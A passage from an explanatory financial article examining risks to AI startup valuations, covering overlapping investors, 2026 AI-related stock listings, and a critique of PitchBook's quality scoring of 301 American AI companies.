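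A fall in several companies' valuations would probably affect the same investors. Worldwide, the number of investors in unicorn rounds has dropped by 66% since the 2021 peak, and 61% of rounds now include six or more investors. When one company's valuation falls, several large funds may lose money at once and become less willing to support their other companies.

The stock market could trigger such a fall. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, listed in June 2026 and was trading below its issue price by mid-July. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras also fell well below their first-day close. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to go public by then. Investors use those two to justify the valuations of younger labs, so a poor reception for either could quickly lower what they would pay for AMI or Ineffable.

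The design software company Figma shows how AI suppliers can hurt other software companies. Its shares more than tripled on their first day of trading, but within 180 days they had lost more than that gain relative to the market. They fell further after Anthropic launched a competing design tool in April 2026. Lovable also competes with the companies whose models it uses.

### PitchBook's quality scores

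PitchBook has tried to measure the quality of AI companies separately from their valuations, and the results look alarming. It scored 301 American AI companies from 0 to 10. The median was 4.6, and 140 companies scored below 4.5, in the tier PitchBook calls "distressed". Only five reached the "strong" tier or better.

The score is a weighted average of five judgements:

- Revenue quality counts for 25%. It covers things like how many customers stay and how much profit each sale brings.
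- Capital efficiency counts for 20%, and compares the value a company has created with the money invested in it.
- Governance counts for 20%, including how much depends on the founder.
- The durability of the company's advantage over competitors counts for another 20%.
- Control over computing power makes up the remaining 15%.

PitchBook attaches wide confidence bands to the scores because private companies disclose so little. OpenAI scored 4.2 in the first-quarter report and 6.0 in the second, though PitchBook says the two reports aren't comparable because it revised its method. A change of that size would move many companies into or out of the distressed tier because the median is so close to the 4.5 cut-off, so the figure of 140 could easily have been much higher or lower.

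The scores are meant to help check the valuations, but they also depend partly on them. Capital efficiency, which makes up a fifth of the score in the first-quarter report, is the valuation divided by the money raised, so a company's score improves when investors pay more for its shares.

PitchBook also finds that companies that build their own AI models score 6.2 on average, compared with 7.2 for other large unicorns. Almost 0.6 points of this gap come from the component that makes up 15% of the score, which PitchBook grades differently for the two groups. It grades model builders on their control of computing power, where they average 3.7, and the others on how fast they carry out their plans, where they average 7.5.

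None of Europe's fast unicorns is among the 301 companies, all of which are American. The nearest comparison for AMI and Ineffable is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab with no revenue and a $32 billion valuation. It scored 2.3 in the first-quarter report, the lowest of the six companies covered, with 1 out of 10 for revenue quality. Any lab without sales is bound to do badly on that measure. The low score reflects how little evidence supports the valuation, but it doesn't indicate whether the research will succeed.
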